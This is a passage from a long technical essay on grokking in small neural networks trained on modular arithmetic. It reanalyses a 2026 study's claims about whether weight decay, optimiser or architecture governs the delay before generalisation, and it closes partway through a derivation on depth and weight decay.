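# Is grokking determined by regularisation and optimisation rather than architecture?

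## What is grokking, and what would it mean for one factor to determine it?

Grokking occurs when a neural network fits its training data early in training but generalises to new data only much later. In between, its accuracy is near 100% on the training examples but stays poor on unseen ones. Accuracy on unseen examples then rises, often abruptly, to near 100% as well. Researchers study grokking mostly on small arithmetic tasks, where training takes little compute and they can list every right answer.

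Researchers disagree about what determines how long that stretch lasts and whether the climb comes at all. The candidates are regularisation (pressure on the network to keep its parameters small), optimisation (the rule that turns errors into parameter changes) and architecture (how the network is built). Manir and Rupa (2026) conclude in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* that the interaction between regularisation and stable optimisation is the primary determinant, rather than architecture. In the same month, Yildirim (2026) reported in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* two architectural changes that each eliminate the delay on modular addition.

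### The task and the two curves

Modular addition works like addition on a clock face. With modulus 97, the numbers run from 0 to 96 and sums wrap round, so 90 + 10 gives 3. There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 ordered pairs (a, b), each with one right answer out of 97. The experimenter trains the network on a random share of the pairs (the training fraction) and tests it on the rest. Manir and Rupa train on 20%, or 1,882 pairs, and hold out 7,527. The inputs carry no numerical information. Each number, such as 41, is only a symbol, which the network represents by a list of adjustable numbers called an embedding. The network can therefore answer an unseen pair only by learning from the training pairs how the symbols relate.

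Plotting accuracy against training steps, where one step is one update of the parameters, gives a training curve and a test curve. Let $T_{\text{train}}$ be the first step at which training accuracy reaches 99%, and $T_{\text{grok}}$ the first step at which test accuracy does. The grokking delay is

$$\Delta T = T_{\text{grok}} - T_{\text{train}}.$$

In Manir and Rupa's example run, a small, plain fully connected network fits its training pairs by step 1,000 but doesn't pass 99% accuracy on the test pairs until step 33,000.

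For thousands of steps in between, test accuracy sits at about 19.9%, which they describe as near chance. Blind guessing would score 1/97, or about 1%. The design of the network probably explains the difference. It adds the embeddings of a and b before doing anything else, so it must give (a, b) and (b, a) the same answer. About 20% of the test pairs have their mirror image in the training set, and a network that had only memorised its training pairs would get those right. If so, the network is only memorising during the plateau, and its accuracy is above chance because of the architecture.

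### How it came to light

Power, Burda and colleagues, a team mostly from OpenAI, first reported grokking in *Grokking* (2022). According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), a team member forgot to stop a training run before going on vacation, and the network became accurate on unseen data in the meantime. The name comes from a word the novelist Robert Heinlein invented for understanding something so thoroughly that one becomes part of it.

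Power and colleagues' main example was division modulo 97, with half the table used for training. A small Transformer fitted its training data in under 1,000 steps but needed close to a million to do as well on the other half. They ran this example without weight decay, the main regulariser in this literature, to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. They also found that the time to generalisation depends heavily on the amount of training data. On a harder task, composing permutations of five objects, each percentage point of data removed in the 25–30% range lengthened the median time to generalisation by 40–50%, which compounds to a factor of between five and eight over five points. With plenty of data, performance on the training and held-out data improves more or less together and there is little delay to explain, so a comparison of any other factor has to hold the training fraction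 fixed.

Power and colleagues believed that the phenomena they studied were "architecture-agnostic", though every network in their paper was a Transformer. Some researchers suspected that the Transformer itself was the cause until grokking appeared in other networks, as *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) recounts. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved that grokking occurs even in ridge regression, a linear model with no hidden layers, under gradient descent with weight decay. They also showed that tuning the training settings can lengthen the delay or eliminate it. So grokking doesn't need any particular network architecture, but among networks that do grok, a change of architecture might still alter the delay, whether by a tenth or by a factor of ten.

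### What a grokked network has learned

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took apart a one-layer Transformer that had grokked addition modulo 113. Its embeddings place the numbers on circles. For a few whole-number frequencies $k$, the number $a$ becomes the angle $w_k a$ with $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, which the network stores as a sine and a cosine. The later layers combine these through the trigonometric addition formulas into the sine and cosine of $w_k(a+b)$. The score for each candidate answer $c$ is then approximately a weighted sum of terms

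$$\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big),$$

and every term peaks at the right $c$. A single frequency would be a poor guide, because some wrong answer always gets more than 99.8% of the top score. Several frequencies agree fully only on the right answer. This network used five, and when Nanda and colleagues deleted nearly all the other frequency components from its output, its error went down.

They also found that the circular solution forms well before test error drops. The network memorised during roughly the first 1,400 steps and built the circuit over the next 8,000, while test error stayed flat. Test error dropped only in a later phase, when weight decay removed what remained of the memorised solution. Without weight decay or some other regulariser, their networks did not grok. But the 2022 division run grokked without weight decay, so a factor that seems necessary for grokking in one set-up can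 be unnecessary in another.

### The three groups of factors

Regularisation here mostly means weight decay, which shrinks the parameters by a small proportion at each training step. Its strength is written λ. Training then keeps parameters large only if doing so lowers the error enough to offset the decay.

Optimisation covers the update rule and its settings. Training computes the gradient of the loss (the measure of error), which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters the opposite way. The learning rate η scales this step. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) uses one learning rate for all parameters. Grokking experiments often run it on the full training set, which removes the randomness. Momentum carries past gradients into the current step. AdamW rescales each parameter's step according to the size of that parameter's recent gradients.

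Architecture covers the form of the network. An MLP is a stack of plain fully connected layers; a Transformer first combines its input tokens through attention, a learned weighting of one token's information against another's, and then applies fully connected layers. Depth is the number of layers. The activation function is the bend that each unit applies to its input: ReLU sets negative values to zero, and GELU is a smooth relative of it. Layer normalisation rescales a layer's activations $z$ to a standard mean and variance,

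$$\mathrm{LN}(z) = \gamma\,\frac{z - \mathrm{mean}(z)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(z)+\varepsilon}} + \beta,$$

with learned γ and β and a small constant ε. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, found that the position of this one operation in a one-layer Transformer strongly changes how fast it groks.

The groups overlap. Adding layer normalisation, for example, changes the architecture but also, to some extent, the effect of the regulariser. The output $\mathrm{LN}(z)$ barely changes if $z$ becomes ten times larger, so when a layer feeds directly into a normalisation, shrinking that layer's parameters hardly alters what the network computes. The same weight decay therefore has a different effect than it would without the normalisation.

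### Why the same λ means different things

The classical way to keep parameters small is an L2 penalty, which adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss, where θ stands for all the parameters. Its gradient is λθ, so SGD without momentum does this:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\big(\nabla L(\theta_t) + \lambda\theta_t\big) = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t).$$

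The right-hand form makes it plain that the penalty simply multiplies every parameter by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proved that this equivalence fails for optimisers that rescale gradients parameter by parameter. Such an optimiser rescales the penalty's gradient along with the rest, and parameters with large gradients then feel less of the pull towards zero. Their remedy, AdamW, keeps the decay outside the rescaling. It tracks a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of its square, and then updates (leaving out a correction for the first steps):

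$$m_{t+1} = \beta_1 m_t + (1-\beta_1)\nabla L(\theta_t), \qquad v_{t+1} = \beta_2 v_t + (1-\beta_2)\nabla L(\theta_t)^2,$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta\,\frac{m_{t+1}}{\sqrt{v_{t+1}}+\epsilon}.$$

Here β₁ and β₂ set how much weight the averages give to older values, and ϵ prevents division by zero. The formula above follows the software library PyTorch, which multiplies λ by the learning rate, as *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) notes. Loshchilov and Hutter did not include this multiplication.

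SGD and AdamW shrink the weights by the same factor, but the gradient term that competes with this shrinkage differs. Suppose the network has memorised its data and all gradients have fallen to a hundredth of their earlier size. The gradient part of the SGD step also falls to a hundredth, so a tiny λ is enough to outweigh it. Under AdamW the gradient part hardly changes, because $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ shrink together and their ratio, which can be up to about 1, stays roughly the same. For a parameter of size 0.1, a λ of 0.001 contributes a pull of 0.0001, which can matter against a small raw gradient but is negligible against a ratio near 1.

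This is why very different values of λ can both be sensible. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as typical for training large language models with AdamW. Manir and Rupa found their shortest delays at λ = 0.001 for an MLP under SGD and at λ = 5 for a Transformer under AdamW, and they describe the second as 5,000 times stronger regularisation. But the learning rates also differed, 0.03 against 0.001, so the products ηλ differ by a factor of about 170. SGD also ran with momentum of 0.9, which multiplies the total effect of each contribution, including the decay, by about ten. The decay alone would therefore shrink the Transformer's parameters about 17 times faster than the MLP's. Even this ratio is not a clean measure of relative strength, because the gradient updates that counteract the decay also differ.

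Regularisation and optimisation therefore cannot be varied fully independently, because doubling η at fixed λ also doubles the rate of decay.

### Whether, when and which

"Grokking is determined by X" can mean that X determines whether grokking occurs, how long it takes, or which solution the network ends up with. A factor can strongly affect one of these and have very little effect on another.

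A factor could determine whether grokking occurs. A run can miss grokking in three ways: it never fits the training data, it fits them but never generalises, or its test accuracy rises together with its training accuracy. Yildirim reports the third outcome, which it would be wrong to count as a failure. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports an example of the second. An MLP and a one-layer Transformer both memorised addition modulo 41 within 500 steps, and the Transformer grokked about 1,600 steps later, but the MLP never did. Manir and Rupa's MLPs grokked modulo 97 in all five runs at a suitable setting, so the failure can't be a property of MLPs in general, even though architecture seems to have decided the outcome in the modulo 41 comparison.

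Whether a run counts as never grokking also depends on how long it is trained. One of Manir and Rupa's two-layer MLPs reached 99% test accuracy only at step 212,000, so with a budget of 200,000 steps it would have been counted as not grokking. Ootani (2026), in *Small Enough to Know Everything*, therefore treats runs that have not grokked when training ends as censored observations, meaning that only a lower bound on the delay is known. Chance also affects the outcome. In an earlier study of a tiny Transformer, *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) changed only the number of processor threads, which alters the order of rounding errors, and 49 of 300 runs switched between grokking and not grokking, although the overall success rate did not detectably change. Whether a configuration groks is therefore better expressed as a proportion of runs over many seeds, the numbers that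 fix each run's random start, than as a yes or no.

A toy model shows how whether and when can come apart. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analyse a simple classifier whose input has one informative feature of strength ε and many features of pure noise. The model fits most of its training data quickly through the noise, then learns the real feature over a time that grows like 1/ε. With suitable starting values, the weight on the real feature settles at

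$$\theta_* = \max\!\Big(0,\; 1 - \frac{\lambda}{\varepsilon q}\Big),$$

where $q$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends mainly on the data. A faint signal makes the delay long, with or without weight decay. Decay that is too strong for the signal makes it infinite, since the weight settles too low for the model ever to reach the target accuracy. Gning and Dohmatob warn that different causes of this sort can produce curves that look much alike.

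Which solution a network reaches is a separate question from how long grokking is delayed. Researchers at MIT found that networks trained on modular arithmetic do not always use the "clock" algorithm, the method of adding angles that Nanda and colleagues described. Some use a "pizza" algorithm, which also places numbers on a circle but combines them differently. Quanta Magazine reports that these two algorithms and their variants made up only about 40% of those the team found. Ootani's tiny Transformer generalised without arranging its embeddings in the textbook circle. Manir and Rupa compared one grokked network of each kind and found 98.5% of the Transformer's embedding energy in five frequencies, against about 75% for the MLPs. One of the Transformer's five is frequency zero, which is the same for every number and cannot help tell them apart, so the contrast may be smaller than it looks.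 Even so, two architectures with equal delays could learn different solutions, and measuring the delay would not reveal the difference.

### Main effects, interactions and confounds

Suppose that someone trained two architectures with each of two optimisers and measured these delays. The numbers are invented.

| Delay in steps | SGD | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| Transformer | 80,000 | 40,000 |

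A factor's main effect is the change it makes, averaged over the settings of the other factor. The MLP averages 30,000 steps and the Transformer 60,000, so the main effect of architecture is twofold. The optimiser's main effect is also twofold.

Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the setting of the other. The table shows an interaction if the effect is measured in steps, because AdamW shortens the delay by 20,000 steps for the MLP and 40,000 for the Transformer. It shows none if the effect is measured as a ratio, because AdamW halves both delays. Ratios are the more natural scale because delays range over orders of magnitude. If the bottom right cell were 10,000 instead, the Transformer would take twice as long as the MLP under SGD but half as long under AdamW, so which architecture groks faster would depend on the optimiser. Manir and Rupa report a similar reversal for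 activation functions, where GELU failed in every run at one training setting and was the fastest at another.

Main effects also depend on how widely the experimenter varied each factor. Ootani's earlier study has a real table like this one, but with success rates instead of delays. With 2,000 training examples, raising the modulus from 8 to 10 cut the number of successful runs from ten out of ten to three or four, while swapping one arithmetic formula for another changed it by at most one. With 3,000 examples, nearly every run succeeded and both effects vanished. Claims that one factor is "dominant" have the same problem. Manir and Rupa varied λ over a 500-fold range for each architecture, but there is no obvious equivalent of a 500-fold change in architecture.

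A confound is a second factor that changes together with the one under study. Singh and colleagues found one when they studied a constant that multiplies the network's output, a standard control that is supposed to set how much the network's internal features change in training. The confound was the learning rate, which researchers usually lower as they raise the constant. In their Transformers, larger constants slowed grokking when the learning rate was lowered this way, but smaller constants slowed it when the learning rate was held fixed.

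Confounds can hide an effect as well as create one. Suppose the experimenter had filled in only two cells of the invented table, the MLP with SGD and the Transformer with AdamW. Both show 40,000 steps, so architecture would seem to make no difference, although the Transformer takes twice as long as the MLP under either optimiser. Manir and Rupa compared architectures in this way, training their MLPs with SGD and their Transformers with AdamW, and they acknowledge that fully isolating architecture from optimisation remains an open challenge.

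## Do Transformers and MLPs grok at different speeds once each is tuned?

Manir and Rupa give four values for the ratio of the Transformer's mean grokking delay to the MLP's. Their early estimate was 2.18, which they revised to 1.11 and then, after another round of tuning, to 1.90. A repeat on multiplication gave 1.42. In the abstract they quote 1.11 and conclude that the gap "largely disappears", but in the body they call 1.90 the definitive figure and treat it as a real but moderate effect of architecture. The runs are too few, and their results vary too much, to support either conclusion, and the design also has a problem that more runs would not fix.

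### The design

Manir and Rupa draw a random 20% of the addition table modulo 97 once and train every network on the same pairs, using all of them in every update. They keep the fraction this small to preserve the delay before generalisation. Since the split never changes, the spread across seeds reflects differences in starting parameters but not in training pairs. The reported spread would probably be wider if each seed also used a new split.

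A run that doesn't reach 99% test accuracy within its budget, usually 400,000 to 800,000 steps, is recorded as not grokking and left out of the mean. Leaving these runs out makes unreliable settings look faster than they are, but it matters little for the architecture comparison, where each final mean covers five runs. Some settings elsewhere in the study have only three runs.

The Transformer has one layer of width 512 with four attention heads. Manir and Rupa train it with AdamW at η = 0.001 and λ = 1, the values Nanda and colleagues used. For the MLP, which has four layers of width 512, they use SGD with momentum 0.9, η = 0.03 and λ = 0.0005. Both networks use the GELU activation.

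| Task and weight decay (MLP, Transformer) | MLP delay | Transformer delay | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, λ = 0.0005 and 1 | 45,600 ± 5,550 | 50,800 ± 22,565 | 1.11 |
| Addition, λ = 0.001 and 5 | 26,800 ± 6,419 | 50,800 ± 38,745 | 1.90 |
| Multiplication, λ = 0.001 and 5 | 24,800 ± 3,347 | 35,200 ± 17,470 | 1.42 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations across runs. The early ratio of 2.18 came from runs in which the Transformer's weight decay and learning rate were poorly chosen, according to Manir and Rupa.

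### Is 1.11 evidence of equality?

In the first comparison, the individual delays are more informative than the means. The five MLP delays were 40, 42, 44, 48 and 54 thousand steps, and the five Transformer delays were 30, 32, 42, 74 and 76 thousand. Two Transformer runs were faster than all five MLP runs, and two were slower than all five. The Transformer was slightly faster by the median, at 42,000 steps against 44,000, but 3% slower by the geometric mean, which suits a quantity that varies by ratios.

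The observed difference is small, but the true difference may not be, because five runs that range from 30,000 to 76,000 steps give an imprecise estimate of the mean. A 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two means runs from the Transformer being about 22,000 steps faster to its being about 33,000 steps slower. The Transformer could therefore take anywhere from half to 1.7 times the MLP's 45,600 steps. The data are consistent with equal speeds and with a sizeable gap in either direction.

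### Where the 1.90 came from

Manir and Rupa then varied λ separately for each network, with three runs per value, and repeated the comparison with five runs at the value that had the shortest mean delay, which was λ = 0.001 for the MLP and λ = 5 for the Transformer. The ratio rose to 1.90. According to them, the earlier gap looked so small because λ = 1 was a bad choice for the Transformer and made its delay 1.83 times as long.

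The explanation predicts a change in the wrong direction. A bad setting for the Transformer would have slowed it and made the gap look too large, so correcting the setting should have lowered the ratio from 1.11, perhaps to below 1.

The correction also did not speed up the Transformer. Its five-run mean was 50,800 steps at both λ = 1 and λ = 5, though the standard deviations differ, so these are not the same runs entered twice. The MLP's mean fell from 45,600 to 26,800, a factor of 1.70, which accounts for the whole rise in the ratio of the two means from 1.11 to 1.90. This drop of 18,800 steps is about five times its standard error, well outside the noise. The change in the ratio therefore shows that λ = 0.0005 was a poor choice for the MLP, but gives very little information about the Transformer.

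### How the screening misled

The factor of 1.83 comes from the three-run screening, where the Transformer averaged 44,000 steps at λ = 1 and 24,000 at λ = 5. With five runs, the mean at λ = 5 more than doubled, as one should expect after picking the best of several noisy settings.

Between λ = 0.5 and λ = 5, the Transformer's screening means were 35,333, 44,000, 65,333 and 24,000. They rise and then drop, with no obvious trend. Suppose that λ made no difference at all in this range and that the true mean was 50,800 at all four settings. Each screening mean averages three runs, so it scatters around 50,800 with a standard error of $s/\sqrt{3}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of a single run. For normally distributed noise, the smallest of four such means lies on average 1.03 standard errors below the true value:

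$$50{,}800 - 1.03 \times \frac{38{,}745}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 27{,}800.$$

If every setting were equally good, the setting with the shortest delay would thus average about 28,000 steps, and rerunning it would give about 50,000 on average. With the smaller spread found at λ = 1, the shortest delay would average about 37,000. These figures are rough because real delays are skewed, but the observed 24,000 could occur even if λ = 5 were no better than the other settings.

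The same procedure worked for the MLP because its runs vary much less. Its selected setting averaged 25,333 steps in the screening and 26,800 over five runs. The MLP search also bracketed the best λ, since networks with twice that value couldn't fit the training data. The Transformer's selected λ was the largest that Manir and Rupa tried, so its best setting may lie beyond that range. It would be more accurate to call the MLP tuned and the Transformer partly tuned.

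The Transformer's delay may vary more between runs than the five-run comparison suggests. At λ = 0.0005, the MLP's screening mean of 45,333 equals the mean of the first three seeds in the earlier comparison, so those are presumably the same runs. The Transformer's screening runs at λ = 1 average 44,000, but no three of its five earlier runs do, so the screening runs were different. Together, the eight runs at λ = 1 average 48,250. If the screening runs at λ = 5 are also separate from the earlier ones, the eight runs there average 40,750. In that case, λ = 5 shortens the Transformer's delay by about 16%, which is small compared with the variation between runs.

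### Is 1.90 evidence of a gap?

Welch's test compares two means without assuming that the two groups have the same spread, which suits this case. It divides the difference between the means by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{50{,}800 - 26{,}800}{\sqrt{\dfrac{38{,}745^2}{5} + \dfrac{6{,}419^2}{5}}} \approx \frac{24{,}000}{17{,}600} \approx 1.4.$$

How large $t$ must be to count as significant depends on the effective number of degrees of freedom. Writing $u$ for the Transformer's term under the root and $w$ for the MLP's, Welch's formula gives

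$$\nu = \frac{(u+w)^2}{u^2/4 + w^2/4} \approx 4.2.$$

That is barely more than the four degrees of freedom of a single group of five runs, because the Transformer contributes about 97% of the uncertainty. At the usual 5% level, $t$ would have to exceed about 2.7. A value of 1.4 gives a p-value of about 0.24, meaning that if the two networks had the same true mean delay, a difference at least this large would occur in roughly one experiment in four. The 95% interval runs from the Transformer being about 24,000 steps faster to it being about 72,000 steps slower.

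The test assumes that the delays are roughly normally distributed. The Transformer's delays have a mean of 50,800 steps and a standard deviation of 38,745, and a delay can't be negative, so they are probably skewed, with one or two very late runs raising the mean. Five runs are too few to correct for this with any confidence, or to establish whether the two networks' delays are equal or different. With these standard deviations, detecting a true difference of 24,000 steps 80% of the time would take just over 20 runs of each network.

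The difference in spread is better supported than the difference in means. The Transformer's standard deviation is four to six times the MLP's in all three comparisons. If the delays are normally distributed, even the smallest of these differences would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Manir and Rupa attribute the Transformer's scatter to the "slingshot", an oscillation during training, and suggest that attention makes a network more sensitive to it. But the work they cite for the slingshot, by Thilak and colleagues in 2022, is a study of adaptive optimisers, which include AdamW. Only the Transformers were trained with one, so the scatter could as easily come from AdamW as from attention.

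### The repeat on multiplication

For multiplication modulo 97, Manir and Rupa leave out pairs containing a zero, since their product is always zero, which leaves 96 × 96 = 9,216 pairs. They keep λ = 0.001 for the MLP and λ = 5 for the Transformer. All ten runs grokked, and the MLP was again faster on average. Welch's test gives $t \approx 1.3$, so the gap is no more significant than before.

They describe multiplication as a qualitatively different task and take the smaller ratio as a sign that attention suits multiplication relatively better than addition. But for these networks, the two tasks are nearly the same. Every non-zero number modulo 97 is a power of 5, and multiplying two powers of 5 adds their exponents, which wrap round at 96. The multiplication table is therefore the addition table modulo 96 with the symbols renamed, and a network that starts with arbitrary symbols cannot distinguish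 the two. So the repeat amounts to running the addition experiment again with the modulus lowered by one, and the change from 1.90 to 1.42 is more likely due to chance than to any affinity between attention and multiplication.

It does add some evidence, as a second sample of almost the same experiment. Pooling the two comparisons as if they were independent lowers the p-value to about 0.1. The combined evidence favours a longer delay for the Transformer as Manir and Rupa trained it, but is not conclusive.

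### Whether the two networks learn the same solution

Manir and Rupa also measured how far each network's embeddings rely on a few frequencies. They treated each column of the embedding matrix as a function of the input number, from 0 to 96, split it into waves of frequency 0 to 48, and calculated the share of total energy in the five strongest frequencies. In an untrained network the share would be a little over a tenth. After grokking it was 98.5% for the Transformer, 74.7% for the GELU MLP and 75.6% for an MLP with ReLU. All three had learned solutions built from waves, as the Fourier account of Nanda and colleagues predicts.

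Manir and Rupa infer that attention promotes sparsity and enforces a cleaner algorithm. They add that a more concentrated solution may be more brittle, which may explain why the Transformer's delays vary so much. Both suggestions rest on one network of each kind. The measure also doesn't separate how many frequencies a network uses from how cleanly it uses them. A network that used seven equally strong frequencies with no residue would score 5/7, or 71%, so the MLPs' lower scores may reflect more frequencies rather than less clean use of them.

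Even if the difference is real, weight decay rather than attention could explain it. Nanda and colleagues found that weight decay removes whatever the circular solution doesn't need. At these settings, decay alone would shrink the Transformer's parameters about 17 times faster than the MLP's.

The two MLPs shared two of their five strongest frequencies, 6 and 21, which Manir and Rupa take as a hint of a common algorithm. Two random sets of five would overlap that much about 8% of the time. Both networks also used seed 0, so they may have started with the same embeddings and kept the frequencies that were strongest in them.

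### What "matched" leaves unmatched

Manir and Rupa describe the first comparison as using matched hyperparameters, by which they mean that each network's settings were chosen separately. The two networks share training data, width, activation and batch size, but differ in learning rate, weight decay and optimiser. This is a reasonable way to test which combination of network and settings groks faster, but it confounds the architecture with the optimiser.

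Manir and Rupa acknowledge this limit at the end of the paper and explain it by stability. They say Transformers need AdamW with strong weight decay to grok reliably, while MLPs grok reliably under SGD with weaker weight decay. If that is right, it explains why they did not train a Transformer with SGD, but not why they did not train an MLP with AdamW. Adding that one combination would have let them compare the two architectures under a single optimiser, and the two optimisers on a single architecture.

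Based on the reported dimensions, the Transformer also has more parameters than the MLP, about 3.25 million compared with about 1.15 million. It also has layer normalisation and residual connections (paths that carry a layer's input past it unchanged), which this MLP lacks.

The MLP's apparent lead may come from how the two networks treat their inputs. The MLP adds its two embeddings, so it treats a + b and b + a alike from the start, whereas the Transformer marks the two positions differently and has to learn that order is irrelevant. With 20% of the pairs in the training set, the chance that a sum appears in at least one order is 1 − 0.8² = 36%, so the MLP in effect trains on 36% of the distinct sums and the Transformer on 20%. Since the time to generalise depends so heavily on the amount of data, this difference could explain the MLP's whole lead, or even hide an advantage of the Transformer.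 *Exploring Grokking* (2024) reports a similar effect, in which one of two ways to encode modular addition needed a larger share of the table before the network generalised.

### Comparisons under one optimiser

Several studies have trained MLPs with AdamW, so the missing combination is at least feasible. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) uses AdamW with λ = 1 for both an MLP and a Transformer on addition modulo 113, although some other settings differ between them. Its data include only pairs with a greater than b, so no pair appears in both orders and an MLP that adds its embeddings gains nothing from the symmetry of addition.

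Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, come closest to the comparison that Manir and Rupa left out. They trained a one-layer Transformer and an MLP with two hidden layers on addition modulo 97, both with full-batch AdamW at η = 0.001 and with 40% of the table. Their MLP places the two embeddings side by side instead of adding them, so it has no built-in symmetry either. These are the median steps at which test accuracy reached 99%, counted from the start of training:

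| Weight decay | Transformer (3 runs) | MLP (4 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 2 | 1,400 | 1,420 |
| λ = 0.5 | 7,700 | 5,800 |

The two networks take equally long to grok at λ = 2, but the Transformer takes a third longer at λ = 0.5. Truong and colleagues report about 20% variation between runs of the same configuration, so with three or four runs per network, a difference of a third is suggestive at best. Raising λ from 0.5 to 2 had a much larger effect than switching networks, shortening the time by a factor of 5.5 for the Transformer and 4.1 for the MLP. This is the best support so far for the view that the choice between a Transformer and an MLP matters little, and it comes from a design that holds the optimiser fixed. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the MLP has about 460,000 parameters and the Transformer about 220,000. Both networks also grok many times sooner than Manir and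 Rupa's, probably in large part because they have twice the data, and a ratio measured on them may not hold for longer delays.

*Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) reports in an appendix that, with the same training parameters, an MLP generalised faster than a Transformer on modular multiplication and ended up performing equally well. The suggested reason is again that the MLP receives both embeddings side by side in one vector, while a Transformer must first bring their information together through attention.

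Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, found a much larger difference in the opposite direction. Verma trained five networks with AdamW at η = 0.001, in batches of 512, on half of the table modulo 97. The networks were two sizes of Transformer, a four-layer MLP, an LSTM (a recurrent network that reads its inputs one at a time and keeps a memory of them), and Mamba (a more recent sequence model that also works without attention). Each run lasted 10,000 passes through the training data. Verma varied λ and estimated the value at which half the runs grok in that time.

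| Network | λ at which half the runs grok | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, small | 0.0077 | 0.0056–0.0106 |
| Transformer, medium | 0.0128 | 0.0076–0.0194 |
| Mamba | 0.0144 | 0.0106–0.0159 |
| LSTM | 0.0365 | 0.0299–0.0473 |
| MLP | 0.0511 | 0.0495–0.0591 |

At λ = 0.03, all ten Mamba networks grokked, but only two of the ten LSTMs and none of the ten MLPs did. All thirty runs used the same task, optimiser, learning rate, weight decay and training budget, so at this setting the architecture accounts for the difference in how many grokked in time.

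The size of the MLP's disadvantage is less certain. The two Transformer figures pool addition with subtraction, multiplication and division, while the other three are for addition alone. Verma's estimate for the small Transformer on addition alone, from a separate set of runs, is 0.0158. The MLP's threshold would then be about three times the small Transformer's, instead of nearly seven times. Verma also did not match the networks for size (the LSTM has about nine times as many parameters as the small Transformer) and did not propose a mechanism for the ordering.

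A higher threshold also implies a longer delay, because the training budget is fixed and the threshold is the λ at which a typical run only just groks before training stops. If the delay is roughly proportional to 1/λ, as Truong and colleagues find under AdamW, Verma's MLP would take at least three times as long to grok as the small Transformer at the same weak λ. Truong and colleagues' own MLP grokked about as fast as a Transformer at λ = 2, but it had two hidden layers rather than Verma's four, and far stronger weight decay. With the optimiser held fixed, an MLP can therefore grok about as fast as a Transformer, somewhat faster or several times slower, depending on the MLP's design and how strongly its parameters decay.

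## Do depth and activation function decide whether a network groks?

Manir and Rupa report that MLPs with four hidden layers consistently fail to grok, and that eight-layer networks grok again once they have skip connections and layer normalisation. But the four-layer MLP they compared with the Transformer grokked in every run. Weight decay explains this difference and part of what they found about activation functions.

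### The depth-4 failure

In the depth experiment, Manir and Rupa trained five GELU networks at each of three depths, using SGD with η = 0.01 and λ = 0.002.

| Depth | Width | Design | Fitted the training data | Grokked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 | plain | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 4 | 256 | plain | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 8 | 512 | residual | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The depth-8 networks differ from the others in more than depth. They are twice as wide and are built from two-layer blocks, each with layer normalisation at the start and a skip connection that adds half of the block's output to its input. Manir and Rupa also clipped the gradient at this depth, capping its overall size at 1. With five runs per depth, the difference between four successes and three is too small to rank depth 2 against depth 8. The only clear contrast is with depth 4, where all five runs failed.

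Manir and Rupa suggest that the depth-4 networks memorised the training data and that this solution was "too entrenched" to escape. Their results contradict this. They list the step at which each depth-2 and depth-8 network reached 99% training accuracy, including those that never grokked, but no such step for any depth-4 network. For the same configuration in their activation experiment, they give the opposite explanation, that weight decay kept the network from memorising at all.

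Their weight-decay sweep supports the second explanation. The plain depth-4 MLPs from the Transformer comparison, with width 512 and η = 0.03, grokked reliably at λ = 0.0005 and 0.001. At λ = 0.002, with the same width and learning rate, none of three networks reached 99% training accuracy within 60,000 steps. A wider network and a higher learning rate are therefore not enough for depth 4 to grok at λ = 0.002, but halving λ is. Verma's four-layer MLP, trained with AdamW, also grokked in all ten runs at λ = 0.07.

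Depth still has an effect, which depends on weight decay. At λ = 0.002 and width 256, the depth-2 networks fitted their data within 2,000 steps and the depth-4 networks never did. The deeper network tolerates less weight decay, but it groks reliably when the decay is within its limit.

### Why a deeper network tolerates less decay

In a plain network without normalisation, the size of the output scales roughly with the product of the sizes of the weight matrices. Manir and Rupa's depth-2 MLP has four weight matrices, counting the embedding and the output layer, and their depth-4 MLP has six. If weight decay shrinks every matrix by 10%, the output falls to about 0.9⁴ = 66% of its original size in the first network and 0.9⁶ = 53% in the second. The deeper network needs larger weights to compensate, but weight decay keeps shrinking them.

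For a linear network, which has no activation functions, the limit has an exact formula. Suppose the data contain one feature of strength $a$ and the network passes it on with strength $s$. If the network has $L$ equally strong weight matrices, each contributes a factor of $s^{1/L}$, and the squared error plus the L2 penalty is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a-s)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,L\,s^{2/L}.$$

At a minimum with $s$ above zero, the derivative vanishes, which gives

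$$\lambda = (a-s)\,s^{\,1-2/L}.$$

With three or more matrices, the right-hand side is zero at both $s=0$ and $s=a$ and peaks in between. If λ is higher than the peak, the equation has no solution and training drives $s$ to zero. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, give the height of the peak as

$$\lambda_c = \frac{1}{1-k}\left(a\,\frac{1-k}{2-k}\right)^{2-k}, \qquad k = \frac{2}{L}.$$

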